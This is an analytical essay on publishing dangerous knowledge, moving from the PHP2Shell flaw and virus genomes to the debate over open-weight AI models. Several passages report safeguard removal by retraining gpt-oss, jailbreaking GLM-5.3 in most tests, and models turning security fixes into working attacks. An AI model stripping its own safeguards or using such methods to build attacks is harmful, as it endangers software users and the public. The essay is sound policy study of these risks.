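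Amazon detected attempted PHP2Shell attacks on 17 October, four days before the patches, as Riley (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks a few highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the bugs themselves. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity began soon after the patches came out and that many servers were running outdated versions. Attacks following a patch are a familiar problem with open code, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

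Reports on the damage differ. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found real attacks in late October but no mass exploitation, and Whittaker agrees that the expected wave of hacks never came. But Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network connected to the US government. By 4 November, Ferreira (2026) had written in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that the exploit "ravages servers". A month later, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the whole thing had been an overreaction. Most likely, a few capable groups did serious damage while most criminals arrived too late or couldn't make the attack work. Whittaker says that the bugs were hard to exploit and that defenders got lucky.

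The episode supports part of Cascio's case. Outsiders could examine PHP because its code was open, and they found a working attack more than two months before anyone detected one in use. But 14 years of open code hadn't been enough to expose the flaw, and the audits that finally did required money, specialists and AI. The defenders also relied on keeping the flaw secret temporarily. Even in software, then, the best policy seems to have been to keep the code open but delay publishing the most dangerous details.

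The October repair was also incomplete. On 19 November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which came from a gap in that repair, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened the same line of attack. Rescorla's worry looks reasonable here, at least for servers that nobody updates.

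### Why other fields differ

Software is an unusually good field for defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that the internet delivers it to millions of machines. PHP shows that patching can go less smoothly than they suggest, but it is still much easier than repairing a human body or an institution.

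They give several examples of published knowledge that exposes weaknesses with no easy remedy. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Criminals have also used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This works because people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch or would much want to change. The advantage to attackers is extreme for nuclear weapons, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

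Shevlane and Dafoe suggest assessing separately how much publication helps attackers and defenders. For attackers, it matters whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, it also matters whether a remedy exists, how many people will work on it and how hard it is to spread. Publication most helps people who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

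This weakens Cascio's claim that malicious groups will get the technology whatever governments do. The claim may be true of a large state with its own scientists, but Joy worried about small groups, many of which would be in the Goldilocks zone. In the invented example, the first 10 attackers could manage without publication, and publication brings in the other 90. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that someone else will publish soon anyway. They think researchers should ask what rule they would want their whole field to follow.

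Their framework doesn't always favour secrecy. They accept that publishing research on a pathogen could make people safer if doctors can develop a treatment reasonably quickly, and they contrast this with HIV, for which decades of work had produced no vaccine. They consider only security, so the other benefits of open science could still justify publishing research that makes people somewhat less safe. They give no way of measuring these factors, so two people could use the same list and disagree about a particular paper.

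### The 1918 flu genome

In October 2005 Jeffery Taubenberger's group published the last three of the eight gene segments of the 1918 flu virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. At the same time a team led by Terrence Tumpey at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that it had rebuilt the live virus. The scientists wanted to know what had made it so deadly, partly so that others could recognise the same features in new strains such as the bird flu then spreading in Asia. They also expected the work to help with vaccines and drugs. A US biosecurity advisory board considered the work beforehand and supported publishing it.

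Joy and Kurzweil objected in the New York Times to publishing the virus's full genome. *Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy* (McCullagh, 2005) reproduces part of their article. They wanted journals to publish particular insights, such as the effect of one mutation, and researchers to share the full genome only with colleagues who gave security assurances. They did not ask scientists to stop studying the virus, and they called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses. Their proposal is much closer to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment than to Joy's original proposal, and it would have kept many of the defensive benefits.

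Nobody is known to have used the genome for an attack in the 21 years since. After the swine flu pandemic of 2009, researchers also found that the vaccine against the new strain protected mice from the 1918 virus. Many people have since had that vaccine or caught a related flu, so a release today would probably kill fewer people than the virus did in 1918.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Joy and Kurzweil were wrong. Few laboratories could build a virus from a printed sequence in 2005. Many more can now, and the genome is still public. The difficulty of the work may explain the lack of an attack so far better than the defence does. Vetted researchers could probably have done the vaccine experiments even if the full genome had not been published, although fewer of them would have had the chance.

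### The SARS-CoV-2 genome

The best biological example for Cascio's argument is the release of the new coronavirus's genome in January 2020. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had sequenced the virus by 5 January, and on 11 January his colleague Edward Holmes posted the genome online for anyone to use. Within two days, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the sequence for a vaccine without needing a sample of the virus. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Laboratories around the world also used the genome to develop tests.

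The two-day figure is slightly misleading, because the design drew on years of earlier research into related coronaviruses. That research was mostly public too, so the case for openness still holds. The larger problem is that American regulators didn't authorise Moderna's vaccine until 18 December. Publishing the genome did little to shorten the trials and manufacturing that took up most of those eleven months, and countries had reported about 1.8 million deaths by the end of the year.

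Publishing was still clearly right, and the six days before the release look like a harmful delay. As in Cascio's plan for sharing data after a detection, the germ was already spreading, and an attacker who wanted it could have got it from a patient. The 1918 virus, by contrast, had disappeared from nature, so publishing its genome gave people a way to obtain something they otherwise couldn't.

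## The same argument over open AI models

Several people have defended open AI with arguments that closely resemble Cascio's, though no source shows that any of them took the argument from him. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard came closest to Cascio's reasoning, but his reference list doesn't include Cascio.

### From Hibbard to Zuckerberg

In *Open Source AI*, a short paper from about 2008, Hibbard argued that the people who design a superhuman AI act on behalf of all humanity, whether they like it or not. Anyone who acts for others may be tempted to serve themselves instead, and Hibbard thought the remedy was transparency, including a published design. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly as it changed, so he wanted as many intelligent people as possible to examine the design for flaws.

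Hibbard admitted that malicious or incompetent people might use the design too, but he expected well-meaning developers to get ahead of them and build AIs that would keep the harmful ones in check. He also rejected the comparison with nuclear and biological weapons. He argued that leaders have reasons not to use those weapons, because doing so would destroy wealth and their own legitimacy, whereas a selfish elite could use AI to become more powerful. That is a good reason to fear an AI controlled by a few people, but it doesn't reduce the danger of letting everyone control one.

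OpenAI's founders made a similar case when they announced the organisation in December 2015. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a critical reply by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes their interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Sam Altman promised that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil", and Altman answered that most people are good and that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor. Elon Musk thought "the best defense against the misuse of AI" was to give AI to as many people as possible. Altman and Musk wanted everyone to have the technology, whether or not they understood it, while Cascio had mostly wanted millions of people to understand dangerous technology.

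The founders had private doubts about openness almost at once. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, responded to Alexander's essay in an email to Musk, writing that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. OpenAI published the email in 2024. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. In 2023 it released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size or design, citing competition and safety.

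In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for open models in a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that they would be safer because more people could examine them, and that if everyone has models of roughly the same generation, governments and large institutions can hold off bad actors because they have more computing power. The second argument relies on a quite different defence from Cascio's, which was millions of volunteers. It might work for finding flaws in software, where more computing power means a more thorough search, but it would do much less against a plague. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

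### Careful and careless developers

Alexander thought OpenAI's founders were worried about the wrong kind of bad actor. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral works faster because he skips the testing, so Dr. Good needs a head start. She might get one if the best researchers join her. But if she publishes her work as she goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while she is still testing.

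Alexander says his argument depends on two assumptions: that AI would go from fairly harmless to superhuman very quickly, and that a powerful AI would be hard to control. He accepts that OpenAI's plan made more sense if progress was slow and AI was easy to control. In the eleven years since, AI has improved very fast, but through a long series of competing models rather than in the single month of his example. Even without so sudden a jump, his worry about the head start applies whenever a careful developer wants more time than the competition allows.

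The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked through this problem in more detail. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, gave different verdicts on different kinds of openness:

- **Science and source code.** Sharing these is probably good in the short run, because more people can use them. Close to the arrival of superhuman AI it becomes dangerous, because it brings the competitors closer together. Suppose a safe design needs six more months of work, or runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead can accept the cost, but one with rivals just behind can't do so without losing the lead.
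- **Safety methods.** Bostrom called openness about these "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else.
- **Capabilities.** Telling people what AI can do helps them prepare, but it may also intensify the race.
- **Goals and governance.** Openness here is generally welcome. Rivals who expect to benefit from the winner's success have less reason to cut corners.

Bostrom also doubted Altman's idea that many AIs would keep each other in check. If developers all start from the same published design, their AIs may share the same flaw and fail together. He considered a compromise in which a developer is open early and closes later, which is roughly what OpenAI did. This avoids the worst risks, but he pointed out that a company that can stop sharing at any time hasn't really committed to sharing the benefits of advanced AI.

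Bostrom's list distinguishes kinds of openness that Cascio had treated as one. But it has no separate entry for a trained model's weights, which are now the main subject of the dispute.

### How a model differs from source code

The weights, or parameters, of an AI model are the numbers that its developer adjusts during training. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. A large model can have hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody can find a mistake by reading through them the way a programmer might in source code.

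Defenders of open AI sometimes overlook this. In *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, a statement for a US Senate forum, Casado (2023) described thousands or even millions of people examining every line of open software, and applied the point to AI. He also claimed, wrongly, that recent advances had solved the problem of explaining how models reach their conclusions. Cascio was more careful in his 2007 talk, noting that evolved software may be opaque even to people who can see the code.

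Repairs also work differently for open models. When PHP's developers fix a flaw, a website that installs the fix is protected, because an attacker has to attack the website's own copy. A person who misuses an open model runs their own copy and has no reason to install anything that makes it safer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers of closed models can watch for misuse, ban users, improve their safeguards and withdraw a model. Once they release the weights, they lose all of these options for good.

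The safeguards that remain in an open model are mostly trained refusals, which a user can remove with further training. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

Open weights help outside researchers a great deal. Researchers can study and alter what happens inside a model, whereas a company's website normally shows only the model's answers. They can attack its safeguards without asking permission, retrain it to test an idea, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. They can also use it on confidential data without sending the data to anyone. AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research.

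This is a kind of distributed scrutiny, but the researchers learn by experiment, since they can't learn much by reading. A company could give selected outsiders the same access without publishing the weights, much as Joy and Kurzweil wanted for the 1918 flu genome, but the company would then choose its own examiners.

### Testing for the worst case

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

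The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version on biology, with access to the web, and another on hacking competitions. The biology version improved a lot but still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version barely improved, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks unless the researchers gave it hints.

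According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even after this training, the model didn't reach the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model did about as well.

This was a much better test than asking an unaltered model dangerous questions and counting its refusals, but OpenAI was testing its own product, and later attackers may have better training methods than OpenAI had in 2025. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with existing open models. If five companies in turn each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say it added little, yet the public ends up with something far more dangerous than at the start. They therefore recommend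 judging the total danger as well as the increase from each release.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could also avoid teaching the model dangerous things. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with biology. They made a list of terms common in hazardous research and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. The strictest version of their filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the total. A milder version, used in the final stage of training, kept flagged documents that a second program judged harmless.

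They then trained several fairly small models from scratch, with and without the filters. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on hazardous biology and just as well on other subjects. This effect also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, using some 300 million tokens (fragments of words). Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

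This is a form of fine-grained relinquishment inside an open model. It is milder than what Kurzweil proposed, since nobody has to give up the knowledge itself. Vaccine researchers can still read the papers, though the model will be less useful to them too.

The papers also remain available to attackers. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model the relevant text, it could use it to answer questions. None of the defences they tried withstood further training combined with supplied documents. They think obtaining good training material may be the attacker's main difficulty, and note that one set of relatively harmless documents and tests cost over $200,000 to make. A similar expense might stop many of the small groups Joy feared, but it wouldn't stop a state.

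It isn't clear how well the method works on large models. OpenAI roughly halved the biology material in gpt-oss's training and saw no substantial effect on its biology scores, possibly because the remaining half was still enough to learn from. Hacking would probably be harder to filter out. Programmers and attackers both need to find flaws in software, so a model that couldn't find them would be of little use to defenders.

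### How far open models lag behind

The dispute matters more because the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by taking the best open model's score and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

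The gap in cybersecurity currently seems longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports the result that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. Other estimates vary, including those in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and in an assessment of GLM-5.2 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Measured by | Date (2026) | Overall lag | Cybersecurity lag |
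|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | 4 months | |
| CAISI | July | about 6 months | about 4 months |
| AISI | July | | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October | | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | about 3 months | |

CAISI found a shorter lag in cybersecurity than overall, so the order isn't fixed. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may be preparing their models for the public tests, in which case the shortest estimates are too short. All of these figures exclude any stronger models that companies have built but not released.

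### What restriction can achieve

The clearest test of restriction so far began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. An open model with similar abilities was available within about five months.

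That model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities. As *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes, the company held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. It then let anyone download them. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI had also found the safeguards on earlier open models easy to get past.

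Z.ai defended the release much as Cascio might have. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the company wanted small security teams and open-source developers to have advanced defensive tools, which a few closed companies would otherwise control. This is reasonable, since PHP's small security team could certainly have used the help. However, Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could also turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Firefox's developers publish their code, so anyone can see a fix before it ships. Open weights have made this old weakness of open source cheaper to exploit.

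Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the Western intelligence alliance's cybersecurity agencies no longer believe that anyone can keep such abilities from malicious people. Cascio would have agreed, and over several years they are probably right. But Anthropic's restriction gave defenders several months, and they used the time well. PHP's developers took about ten weeks to repair their flaw after seeing a working attack, so a delay of five or six months is long enough to matter in software. It would matter less in biology, where Moderna's vaccine took eleven months from published genome to authorisation.

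A ban on open weights in the United States alone would achieve little, because the best open model is Chinese and is about three months ahead of the best American one. This supports Cascio's view that rivalry between states defeats restriction. A worldwide ban would face Joy's problem of verification, since weights are easy to copy and hide. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post from February 2026, warns that the only proposals for containing dangerous open models amount to something like global surveillance. Its author worries about open models but doesn't want to lose them, because they are one of the few checks on the leading AI companies.

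### Who holds the power

A three-month lag is a check on those companies because customers who dislike a company's prices or rules can switch to an open model that is nearly as good and that nobody can take away. The open model may also be cheaper. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and $46 with GLM-5.2. While the lag stays this short, no company is close to having the single all-powerful AI that Altman feared.

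The same short lag makes it hard for a careful company to slow down. In Bostrom's example, the developer needs six months to make an AI safe. A company that paused for six months today could end up behind a model that anyone can download, and its closed rivals might overtake it even sooner. Alexander blamed this danger on careful developers who publish their work, but a less cautious company nearly caught up even though Anthropic hadn't published Mythos's weights.

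Measuring how far open models lag in months could also become misleading. If AI starts to improve much faster, three months might separate an ordinary model from an overwhelmingly powerful one, and having the older model would offer little protection. Most people who download a model couldn't train its successor, so they depend on a few companies to keep publishing. Those companies can stop whenever they like, as OpenAI did, although people would keep the copies they already had.

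Cascio's complaint about "a power elite" fits this situation better than it fitted Joy. Anthropic and OpenAI still build their most capable hacking models and decide which organisations may use them. Their advantage currently lasts about six months before an open model catches up.
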